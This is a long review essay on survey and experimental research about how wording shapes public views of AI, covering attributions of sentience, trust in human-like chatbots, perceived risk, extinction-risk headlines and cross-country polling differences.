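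Adding "sentient" to a survey question about AI changes its meaning. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) compares answers about "robots/AIs" with answers about "sentient robots/AIs". The two sets of answers came from different rounds of the survey, so any difference could reflect the added word, the passage of time, or both.

They did show respondents a definition of sentience, which matters because the word also has a weaker meaning. A person who takes "sentient" to mean "able to sense its surroundings" could reasonably call a self-driving car sentient without thinking that it feels anything. "Conscious" can similarly mean merely awake or aware. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey of AI researchers and the public that used a third term, "subjective experience", which is less familiar but harder to misunderstand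 in this way. To measure how a definition affects answers, a pollster would have to show it to only a random half of the sample.

The answer options can matter even more than the noun. Colombatto and colleagues found that 57 percent of their participants attributed some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT, while the Sentience Institute's figure was 17 percent. But the 57 percent includes everyone who chose a number above 1 on a scale from 1 (ChatGPT clearly lacks consciousness) to 100 (it clearly has it). The median answer was 6. Someone who picked 6 would probably choose "no" or "not sure" if the options were "yes", "no" and "not sure". Both percentages can be correct, but a headline saying that most Americans think ChatGPT may be conscious would give a very different impression from one saying that most do not think any AI is sentient.

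Another question began "If you had to guess" and asked how many years from now robots or AIs "will be sentient", which implies that they eventually will be. The public's typical forecasts for sentient AI and other advanced systems fall within two to five years, which is hard to reconcile with only 35 percent calling sentient AI possible. The forecasts are better evidence of how soon people expect sentient AI if it comes than of whether they expect it.

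### Feelings and advice

Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether people who see a mind in ChatGPT rely on it more. Participants answered 40 questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. They then saw an answer they believed was ChatGPT's, but which came from an earlier participant, and could change their own. When the two answers conflicted, people switched 58 percent of the time.

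People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence 10 points higher switched about 3 percentage points more often. Those who credited it with more feelings switched somewhat less often, though the conventional test was only just significant (p = 0.042). People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious reported trusting it more in general, but they did not switch more often, at least when the subject was populations. The data fit "no relationship" between consciousness ratings and switching about 50 times better than a positive one.

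These findings don't show whether wording matters, because everyone read the same short introduction to ChatGPT and the researchers measured people's beliefs without trying to change them. Someone who has had good results from ChatGPT at work might both rate it as intelligent and follow its advice, regardless of how newspapers describe it.

Taking advice is also a poor measure of moral concern. People rely on a calculator's answers without worrying about its welfare, but they do worry about the welfare of dogs, which can't give advice.

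### New words or new facts?

Several experiments have changed how people see an AI's mind by describing the AI differently, though most also gave people new information about it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Allison Chen and colleagues studied 470 people, who watched either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos had the same narrator, animation style and explanation of how the models learn. Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

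The companion video raised these ratings in the first study and again nine months later in a second study with 604 people. The machine and tool videos did not significantly lower them compared with no video. Perhaps most people already thought of language models as machines or tools, so they learned little from the videos. But with about 117 people per group, the first study could easily have missed a small drop.

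The result shows that a short message can change beliefs about an AI's mind. Hou and colleagues' experiment with human verbs did not measure those beliefs. But the companion video described language models as possible social partners with agency and intentions, so viewers who then rated the models higher on intentions may simply have believed the narrator. The ratings also covered mental capacities, not how people should treat the models.

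In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 2,702 people. They described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient, both or neither. Calling it sentient increased mind perception and moral consideration more than calling it autonomous did. Calling it sentient also made it seem more autonomous, while calling it autonomous had less effect on how sentient it seemed. A verb such as "decides", which suggests autonomy, is therefore less likely to have much influence on moral concern.

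In the second experiment, the description of a sentient AI greatly increased mind perception but had little or no effect on the moral measures. One reason may be that participants rated the mind of the AI in the story but gave their moral views about AI in general. They could believe that the fictional AI felt pain without becoming more concerned about other AIs.

These descriptions also made factual claims, so the extra concern they produced is not a framing effect. The same applies to *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), an experiment in which people judged AIs with different combinations of features, such as a human-like body and emotional expression. Changing these features changes the AI being judged, not just the wording used to describe it.

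A real test of wording would describe the same event in different words. Suppose a user types insults and a chatbot prints "Please stop, this hurts". One version of the story could report exactly that, and the other could report that the chatbot "begged its abuser to stop". "Begged" implies distress, and "abuser" implies that the user did something wrong. The Sentience Institute's questionnaire asks people whether they have witnessed "robot abuse". The word "damage" would have left open whether a robot can be a victim.

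Such verbs might also lead readers to infer a mind from how something is treated. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues cite research in which people attributed a capacity for pain to digital characters after seeing them harmed, and in which imagining someone being kind to a robot made the robot seem to have more of a mind. A story about the "abuse" of a chatbot could therefore make it seem more able to feel, even if the writer never mentions feelings.

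These effects may not persist when people interact with the actual system. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reports that framing influenced how much of a mind people saw in a robot in a virtual environment but not in the real world. Similarly, Kopp found that wording affected some factory workers who read about a robot but not students who worked with one.

### "It", "she" and the developers' own words

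No published experiment seems to have tested whether changing only "it" to "she" in a description of an AI affects people's moral concern for it. The pronoun alone might have little effect, since sailors have long called ships "she" without believing that ships can feel. "She" also gives the AI a gender, so researchers would need to test "he" too to tell whether any change in concern came from the AI seeming like a person or like a woman.

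Developers have to choose a pronoun for an AI model even when its moral status is uncertain. In the constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic uses "it" but explains that the pronoun is not meant to imply that Claude is a mere object. The company calls Claude's moral status deeply uncertain. Most readers of an ordinary news story about Claude will not see that explanation, only "it" or a headline such as The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Suggests AI Model May Be Conscious Amid Growing Public Distrust*. Readers cannot tell from "may be conscious" whether the chance is 1 percent or 90 percent.

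Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, so its wording could influence how Claude talks about itself. Claude's descriptions of itself might matter more than any press release, because users read a chatbot's own words every day. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites research in which emotional language, references to a personal past and phrases such as "I might be wrong" made a chatbot seem more conscious. If so, a chatbot that expresses careful doubt about its feelings could seem more conscious than one that answers flatly, even when the doubt accurately reflects what its developers know. A flat denial would not be better evidence of whether a chatbot is conscious, since developers can train a model to give that answer too.

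The Cipher Brief's *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) calls AIs "internally hollow" and argues that developers must not train them to act as though they had feelings. "Hollow" is also a metaphor, and it presupposes an answer about moral status just as "suffers" does.

### Two ways to be wrong

If AI systems cannot feel, concern for them is misplaced and can do harm. People may spend time and money protecting something that has no interests, or keep using a product because it seems sad when they try to leave. In 2022, a Google engineer publicly claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, a claim that Google and other scientists rejected. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* mentions a more serious case: a Belgian man took his own life after growing close to a chatbot that he believed was sentient, though one case can't show how much that belief contributed to his death.

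If some AI systems can feel, or come to feel, being indifferent to them would be a mistake, and it could be a very large one because a company can run many copies of the same model at once. Berg (2025) argues in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* that, given the evidence, people can no longer dismiss this possibility for the most advanced systems. But Pauketat, Shank and colleagues write that experts agree sentient AIs do not yet exist. Both statements could be true, since a possibility can be worth taking seriously even when most experts think it has not happened.

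An experiment on wording can't show whether people attribute too much feeling to AI or too little. Suppose that using the verb "begged" for a chatbot raised the share of readers who object to insulting it from 10 to 15 percent. If the chatbot feels nothing, the verb misled 5 percent of readers. If it does feel something, the plainer version left 90 percent of readers indifferent to real distress, and "begged" reduced that share only to 85 percent.

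## Does wording make AI seem more or less dangerous?

Researchers have two opposed predictions about how human-like words affect the perceived risk of an AI system. The trust prediction is that these words lower perceived risk, because people are used to relying on other people and may trust a system more if it sounds human. The will prediction is that they raise perceived risk, because people who think a chatbot can feel may also think it can want things, and a machine with its own aims could seem dangerous.

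Research on other hazards helps show when each prediction should apply. Starting in the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards such as nuclear power and bicycles on many characteristics. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the differences. Hazards scored high on dread if they seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and high on unfamiliarity if they seemed new and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both and bicycles low on both. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it, while unfamiliarity mattered less. These are correlations across hazards, so they don't prove that describing a hazard in terms that arouse more dread makes it seem riskier.

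Bad advice from a chatbot is a familiar kind of harm, since everyone has had bad advice from a person. It usually affects one user, who can often check it, so it should arouse little dread. Losing control of AI, so that people can no longer correct it or turn it off, scores high on dread almost by definition, and nobody has lived through it. The two predictions therefore differ by type of harm:

| Harm | If human-like words build trust | If human-like words suggest a will |
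|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | Seems less likely, because the adviser seems capable and well-meaning | Little change, unless people suspect the adviser of deceiving them |
| Loss of control | Little change, or slightly less worry if the AI seems to share human values | Seems more likely, because a system with its own aims might resist people |

Both predictions could be right, because the same words could make someone more willing to take a chatbot's tax advice and more afraid of what future AI systems might do. Researchers therefore need to ask separately about harm from bad advice and harm from future AI.

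The experiment by Hou and colleagues is the most direct test of whether wording that suggests AI has a will makes people worry more about losing control of it. Human verbs had no detectable effect on this worry, although a set of warnings probably increased it. Most other research is about bad advice from AI.

### A financial adviser called David

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, most of them American, ask a simulated chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, was called either David or a bot with a number, and wrote in either a friendly or a mechanical style. Each person saw one of the eight combinations, chosen at random. Participants then rated how human-like the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

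The researchers measured two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is confidence in the adviser's competence, and affective trust is a feeling that it is warm and cares. They conclude that human-likeness lowers perceived risk by increasing trust. This is true of one route in their statistical model, through cognitive trust, but not of the overall relationship. People who rated the chatbot one point more human-like rated its competence 0.218 points higher, and each extra point of cognitive trust went with a risk rating 0.320 points lower. At the same level of cognitive trust, however, people who saw the chatbot as more human-like thought its advice was riskier:

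Overall association = 0.154 + 0.218 × (−0.320) ≈ 0.084

Each extra point of perceived human-likeness therefore went with slightly more perceived risk. The effect that the trust prediction describes, the second part of the sum, is real but smaller than the first part.

These figures also do not establish causation, because the study randomly assigned the chatbot's design, not how human-like each person found it. The design had weak effects. The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale and the photo by 0.20, while the name David made practically no difference. The eight versions did not differ significantly in either kind of trust. The most human-like version scored 0.57 points higher on human-likeness than the most machine-like one. Even if the overall association between human-likeness and perceived risk were entirely causal, that difference would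 change perceived risk by only 0.57 × 0.084, or about 0.05 points.

People who said they knew more about finance showed a different pattern. The table shows the estimated change in perceived risk for each extra point of human-likeness, excluding affective trust.

| Self-rated knowledge of finance | Through cognitive trust | Direct | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.093 | +0.042 | −0.05 |
| High | −0.060 | +0.161 | +0.10 |

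A more human-like chatbot was associated with slightly less perceived risk among novices and slightly more among knowledgeable people. Reani and colleagues suggest that people who know finance may see warmth as a sign of salesmanship rather than careful analysis. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that the direct effect differs between the two groups is borderline (p = 0.056 in one analysis). The paper's abstract also describes a positive indirect effect for knowledgeable people, but the estimate through cognitive trust is still negative for them, just weaker than for novices.

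Earlier experiments that Reani and colleagues cite also had mixed results. In one, putting human eyes on gambling machines raised perceived risk among people who felt they had little power and lowered it among those who felt powerful. If the same is true of AI, human-like wording might make it seem riskier to people who feel they have no say in how companies use it, and less risky to those who feel in charge.

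All of this concerns AI designed to seem human rather than AI described in human terms, so the experiment can't show how readers would react if a newspaper reported that an AI adviser "believes" shares will rise.

### Risks, progress and two kinds of praise

In an experiment closer to reading the news, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, gave 862 people in Germany an article about a medical chatbot. Everyone read that medical professionals had preferred the chatbot's answers to doctors' in 79 percent of cases. An added paragraph presented either risks, such as false information and poor data protection, or progress, such as faster answers and lower costs.

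Two-thirds of the participants also read a paragraph that described the chatbot as either human-like or machine-like. According to the human-like version, talking to the chatbot often feels like talking to a real person and makes users feel understood. According to the machine-like version, the chatbot's answers are free of prejudice and fatigue, and it can give evidence-based answers within seconds.

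The researchers report that progress framing and machine-like wording both raised trust. The figures, calculated from their coefficients, compare average trust in each version with average trust in the version that had the risks and no description. They are in points on a seven-point scale, for people with average knowledge and experience of AI.

| Framing | No description | Human-like description | Machine-like description |
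|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Progress | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

The machine-like description raised trust among people who had read about risks but not among those who had read about progress. Progress framing raised trust only when the article had no description of the chatbot. Its average effect across the three columns was about 0.14 points, a third of the effect the researchers report. Silva Luna and colleagues had expected the descriptions to work best alongside progress framing and found the opposite. They suggest that a reassuring description is redundant once people have read something positive.

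Sounding like a machine built at least as much trust here as sounding human did, contrary to the assumption behind the trust prediction. A reader who wants accurate medical information may prefer a source that never gets tired to one that seems to listen.

However, the full texts that Silva Luna and colleagues published show that the study compared whole paragraphs of praise rather than single words, and that the two paragraphs praise different things. A reader who trusts a chatbot more after learning that it is consistent and free of prejudice has responded to a claim about its quality. To isolate the wording, the researchers would have had to make the same claim in human and mechanical terms, for example by writing that the chatbot "never loses patience" in one description and that "its output does not vary with the number of questions" in the other.

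The six questions also measured trust in AI as a source of scientific information, not perceived danger. One, on whether such systems give false or misleading information, comes close to measuring the perceived risk of bad advice, but none covered loss of control.

### After a conversation

In the second experiment, 868 other people read about the risks or benefits of using ChatGPT to ease labor shortages, then asked a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. The chatbot was either Kai, which had a picture of a person and a warm style, or InfoBot, which had a picture of a computer chip and a factual style.

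Framing now had no significant direct effect on trust or any other rating. People felt a stronger personal relationship with Kai than with InfoBot, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, but they did not trust Kai significantly more.

The risk article did frighten people more than the progress article, and people who were more frightened trusted the AI less. The estimated drop in trust through fear was about 0.05 points on the seven-point scale. The study randomly assigned the articles but not how frightened people became, so the link between fear and lower trust is again a correlation.

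Silva Luna and colleagues conclude that people judge AI differently when they use it than when they read about it. For framing, this difference may be smaller than it appears. The 0.43-point effect in the first experiment applied only to people who had read no description of the chatbot, and the second experiment had no such group. Averaged over the versions, progress framing raised trust by about 0.14 points in the first experiment and 0.09 in the second. The second article also covered a different subject from the conversation, so people had less reason to apply its warnings to the chatbot.

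### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics worry less about how much people fear AI than about which dangers they fear. They argue that stories about AI wiping out humanity draw attention away from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and fake images. Describing AI in human terms could add to this problem, because a machine that "wants" power is easier to imagine than a faulty statistical model.

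*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. In the third experiment, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years and how much they would matter. The first two experiments included only some of these ratings.

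Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, people who saw these headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. We would expect those ratings to fall if the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. The third experiment found a smaller increase, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

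One result suggests that reading about existential risk may distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about it thought immediate harms would matter less. The difference was 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, well within chance. The average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points, so a small loss of concern remains possible.

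Separate ratings are also a lenient test of distraction, because someone can rate both kinds of harm higher, while a parliament that spends a month on extinction can't spend the same month on biased hiring software. Freire and colleagues similarly argue that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to research money, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also found that people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, so on average the headlines did not reverse people's priorities.

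A story that makes people see more danger may not make them act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilizing them, while jobs and children were the strongest. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to care about dangers with no link to their own lives. If so, the dread that makes a hazard seem risky could also make people avoid thinking about it. The researchers want to mobilize the public, so they were looking for the most effective theme.

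These experiments changed the topic as well as the wording. So did the experiment in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects made Americans more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation.

### Polls that change a word

Some polls vary a single word at random, a method called a split sample. *Appendix C* of a report on American attitudes by GovAI, a research center on AI governance, describes one such test. Each respondent read a statement that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" require careful management, and the term made no significant difference to how far they agreed. But this is a weak measure of perceived danger, because someone could want medicines or airports to be carefully managed without being afraid of either.

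In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans one of three questions, assigned at random, about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. One question gave no arguments. Another quoted an open letter from technology leaders that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". The third quoted both the letter and its critics.

| Question | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
|---|---|---|
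| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The letter only | 61% | 19% |
| The letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concludes that wording seems to have had little effect. Each version was shown to about 333 people, so the margin of error for the difference between two versions is about 7 or 8 percentage points, and the poll could have missed a moderate effect. The letter-only question had received 69 percent support in a larger YouGov poll shortly after the letter appeared. Support for the same wording therefore differed by 8 points between the two polls, twice the largest difference between wordings. The timing, respondents and question order may all have mattered more than the wording.

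Support for a pause is also an indirect measure of perceived danger. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found that Americans who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing or banning it, and so were those who trusted government more. A question could therefore raise support for a pause by making the government sound competent, without making AI sound more dangerous.

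No published poll seems to have randomly assigned respondents to read "AI" rather than "advanced AI" or "superintelligence" in a question about danger, or "extinction" rather than a milder phrase. The available figures for these terms come from separate questions. For example, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that two-thirds of American adults thought advanced AI likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if developed without proper safeguards. But in a 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

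The two questions cover different things, so the gap of about 40 points is not an effect of the word "extinction". Significant harm includes many outcomes short of extinction, and only the question about harm asked people to imagine a lack of proper safeguards. A person could consistently answer yes to the question about harm and no to the one about extinction.

Forecasts also vary with wording. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the median American expected "artificial general intelligence" in two years but "human-level AI" and "artificial superintelligence" in five. Many researchers use the first two terms almost interchangeably. The public apparently considers "general" a lower standard than "human-level", so someone who fears one of these systems may be imagining a different system than a researcher would.

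### Polls that change the question

Some polls keep the same word but change the question about it. Examples include polls from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), the AI Policy Institute (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026) and YouGov (2023).

| Poll | One question | Another question |
|---|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | AI is very or extremely risky for society: 48.6% | AI is very or extremely risky for the average American: 34.7% |
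| AI Policy Institute | Ban local data centers rather than allow them with no AI rules: 57% | Ban local data centers rather than allow them with safety rules: 38% |
| YouGov | Concerned about human extinction from any cause: 43% | Concerned about human extinction caused by AI: 46% |

The answers in the first two rows differ because the questions asked about different things. A technology can be riskier for society than for a typical person, for instance by weakening elections. A voter can sensibly prefer a ban to an unregulated data center but prefer a regulated data center to a ban. The AI Policy Institute reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent in eight "framings", but those questions covered different policies, from national-security testing to required standards, so the range doesn't measure how much the wording mattered.

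The difference between the answers to YouGov's two questions is harder to explain by a change of subject, because extinction from any cause includes extinction caused by AI. YouGov suggests that people are more likely to express concern when a cause is named. The effect is clearer for nuclear weapons, which concerned 66 percent. Dread may play a part, since a nuclear war is easier to picture than an unspecified end of humanity. However, "concerned" can mean that someone thinks an outcome is likely or that they would hate it to happen, so the figures may not be evidence that people misjudged probabilities.

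People can interpret the same question differently. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports an October 2025 survey of 500 Americans on whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20 percent disagreed. Follow-up interviews showed that most had considered only how AI affects individuals, and 62 percent of them agreed. Of the 36 percent who had considered any effects on society, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed.

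Second Raven attributes the contrast entirely to what people had in mind. But nobody assigned these thoughts at random, and people who already disliked AI may have been quicker to mention society. If the explanation is even partly right, a label or metaphor could change poll results by making people think of effects on themselves or on society. For example, "assistant" suggests help with a person's own tasks, while "superintelligence" suggests effects on everyone.

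People can also see AI as dangerous without it mattering much to how they vote. Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but did not name it. They made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. A more frightening word might therefore lead more people to expect a catastrophe while barely changing how many want politicians to deal with AI first.

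## Do attitudes and wording effects differ between countries and languages?

Polls of Americans can't show how people elsewhere feel about AI, or whether a wording change would affect them the same way. In September 2026, two American polling organizations each published a survey of 37 countries, and their headlines seem to conflict. The Pew Research Center found that more people expect AI to cause job losses than job growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*), while Gallup found that optimism outweighs concern (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*).

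Someone can expect AI to destroy jobs and still feel hopeful about it overall, so both can be true. The Pew and Gallup surveys also agree on where people worry most, with Pew finding concern especially widespread in high-income countries and Gallup finding high levels of worry in Western ones. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that Pew questioned more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in the high-income countries Pew surveyed were also more likely to expect job losses than those in the middle-income ones.

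### The same feelings, two different questions

*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. A year earlier, Pew had found more excitement than concern in only two of 25 countries, South Korea and Israel. People can hardly have changed their minds that much in a year, and the two polls covered different sets of countries and asked different questions.

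*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew's 2025 survey of 28,333 adults outside the United States and 5,023 Americans. Most interviews outside the United States took place by phone or face to face. Pew asked whether the "increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The preceding question described AI as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", so people in every country encountered a comparison with humans before giving their opinion.

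| Country | Mainly concerned | Equally both | Mainly excited | No answer | Heard a lot about AI | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% | 47% | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 2% | 45% | 37% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 22% | 36% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | 51% | 70% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 53% | 41% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 17% | 46% |
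| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% | 36% | 72% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 14% | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 21% | 55% |

The middle answer was the most popular in 15 of the 25 countries. When Gallup tested a question that offered only "more hopeful" or "more worried", participants resisted the choice, and one from India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Offering a middle answer also greatly changes the percentages in the United States, but every survey compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) found more negative than positive views.

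The polling company Ipsos (2026) uses a third format in its AI Monitor, a mainly online survey. People agree or disagree with separate statements about "products and services" that use AI. In the newest edition, covering 28 countries, 54 percent agreed that these products had profoundly changed their daily life in the past three to five years, and 66 percent expected them to do so in the next three to five. The 2025 figures, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), were similar, at 53 and 67 percent.

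In the 2025 Monitor, 53 percent said AI products made them excited and 52 percent said AI products made them nervous, so at least 5 percent agreed with both statements, and the overlap was probably much larger. On Pew's question, these people would have had to choose one feeling or the middle answer. Asking about products may also make people think of convenience, while Pew's phrase "increased use" suggests a change they may not have asked for.

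### What explains the gaps between countries?

Income can't fully explain the differences in concern between countries. Brazil is much poorer than the United States but was almost exactly as concerned, while South Korea is rich and was the least concerned of the 25 countries.

People in richer countries have heard more about AI. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per person and the share of people who had heard a lot. Calculated from their percentages, the correlation between having heard a lot and being mainly concerned is also positive across countries, but weak, at about 0.36. Within many countries, however, people who had heard a lot were more likely to be excited. In South Korea, 39 percent of them were mainly excited, compared with 19 percent of those who had heard a little. A pattern across countries can therefore be the reverse of the pattern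 within them, so the cross-country correlation doesn't show that learning about AI makes a person worry.

Concern about AI is more closely related to trust in institutions. Across the 25 countries, the share of people who trust their own country to regulate AI has a correlation of about −0.5 with the share who are mainly concerned about it, or about −0.4 without India, where trust is unusually high. Greece fits the pattern, with 22 percent trusting and 47 percent concerned, but Australia combines high trust (65 percent) with high concern (49 percent). Trust may reduce concern, but people who like AI may also find it easier to believe that their government can handle it.

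AI use is a less convincing explanation. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 65 percent of Spaniards use a chatbot weekly, compared with 37 percent of Britons. Yet in Pew's survey, 39 percent of people in each country were mainly concerned about AI, though Spaniards were somewhat more likely to be excited.

YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compares Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States with Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. English vocabulary may not explain the difference. In Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, where English is an official language, at most 31 percent told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI, though many people there speak other languages at home. YouGov's four English-speaking countries also share much of their news and entertainment. Social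 Europe notes that AI dominates British and American media and politics, but a comparison of countries can't show whether the coverage causes the worry or results from it.

### Answering habits and online samples

Some of the gaps between countries come from how people answer surveys. In Pew's survey, 19 percent of Indians were mainly concerned about AI, but 26 percent gave no answer. Among Indians who did answer, about 26 percent were mainly concerned, which narrows the gap with the United States from 31 points to about 25.

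Researchers have also long observed that people in East Asia choose middle answers more often than Americans do, and 61 percent of South Koreans did so in this survey. This habit could explain some of South Korea's low concern. But among only the people who took a side, 42 percent were concerned in South Korea, compared with 64 percent in Japan and 83 percent in the United States, so Koreans do seem to feel differently about AI.

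Survey results also depend on who takes part. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work. Stanford HAI reports that more than 80 percent of employees in Nigeria and India regularly use AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. But Pew, which interviewed people in person, found that 32 percent of Nigerians and 35 percent of Indians had heard nothing at all about AI.

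The figures don't contradict each other, because Pew surveyed all adults and the Melbourne study surveyed only employees. But the Melbourne survey was online, and its Nigerian participants were more urban and more educated than Nigeria's population. The researchers note that the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education. That adjustment doesn't account for people who are offline, who may differ from internet users of the same age and education.

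Small differences between questionnaires can add to this. In one survey summarized by Stanford HAI, 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", the lowest share of any country surveyed. Pew asked about trust in the United States to regulate AI "effectively", and 44 percent of Americans had at least some. For Indonesia, the two surveys gave almost the same result, 76 and 74 percent. The word "government" may have reminded Americans of politicians they dislike, but the samples also differed.

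### Regulation in seven countries

A survey can avoid some of these problems by randomly varying the question within each country. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set quotas for age, gender and education in each country.

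Participants first rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement "AI requires regulation". Average agreement was above the midpoint in every country surveyed, highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest in South Africa and India. Participants then compared pairs of invented proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal favored either innovation or safety, put either the government or technology firms in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally.

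Overall, people chose proposals that favored safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals that favored innovation. The other two choices mattered about a quarter as much.

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or firms? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
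| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No significant preference (p = 0.072) | Government | National |

Chinese participants were among the strongest supporters of regulation, but they had no significant preference for safety. One possible reason is that some people take "regulation" to mean limits on companies, while others take it to mean state direction of an industry. If so, the average answers to the question about regulation don't measure quite the same opinion in each country.

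"Safety" is also hard to translate. English distinguishes safety (protection from accidents) from security (protection from attackers). German normally uses "Sicherheit" for both, Portuguese "segurança" and Mandarin "ānquán". A German who chooses the safer proposal may partly be thinking of hackers. The ambiguity can't explain the main differences, because German and Mandarin share it and the two countries' results were far apart.

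Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made no difference. The link with perceived risk is only a correlation.

### Does a question mean the same thing everywhere?

Measurement invariance means that a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way in each group. Without it, two countries can give different answers although people in both feel the same. A simple model, leaving out chance errors, is

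Answer = a + b × attitude

where *a* is the answer a person would give with an attitude of zero, and *b* is how far the answer rises for each extra point of attitude. As an invented example, suppose people in two countries have a worry about AI of 4 on a hidden scale from 0 to 10, and *b* is 0.5 in both. If *a* is 1 in the first country and 2 in the second, because people there agree with statements more readily, the average answers will be 3 and 4. A newspaper would report that the second country is more worried.

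Researchers usually check three conditions. First, the same questions must group together in every country. For example, "AI has intentions" and "AI has free will" must be part of the same idea in each. Second, to compare how strongly worry is linked to something else, such as support for a ban, *b* must also be the same across countries. Third, to compare average worry, both *a* and *b* must be the same. Researchers fit one model that forces these values to be equal and another that lets them vary, then check whether the first describes the data much worse. This requires several questions on the same subject, so researchers can't do it with a single headline question.

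Careful translation helps but doesn't guarantee that a question means the same thing in every language. Pollsters often check a translated questionnaire by having a second translator turn it back into English. "Sicherheit" could come back as "safety" and seem correct, even though German readers had also thought of security. The Spanish edition of the Ipsos report begins one statement with "Los productos y servicios que usan IA me ponen..." ("Products and services that use AI make me..."). The natural word for "nervous" here is "nervioso", but "me pone nervioso" can also mean that something irritates the speaker.

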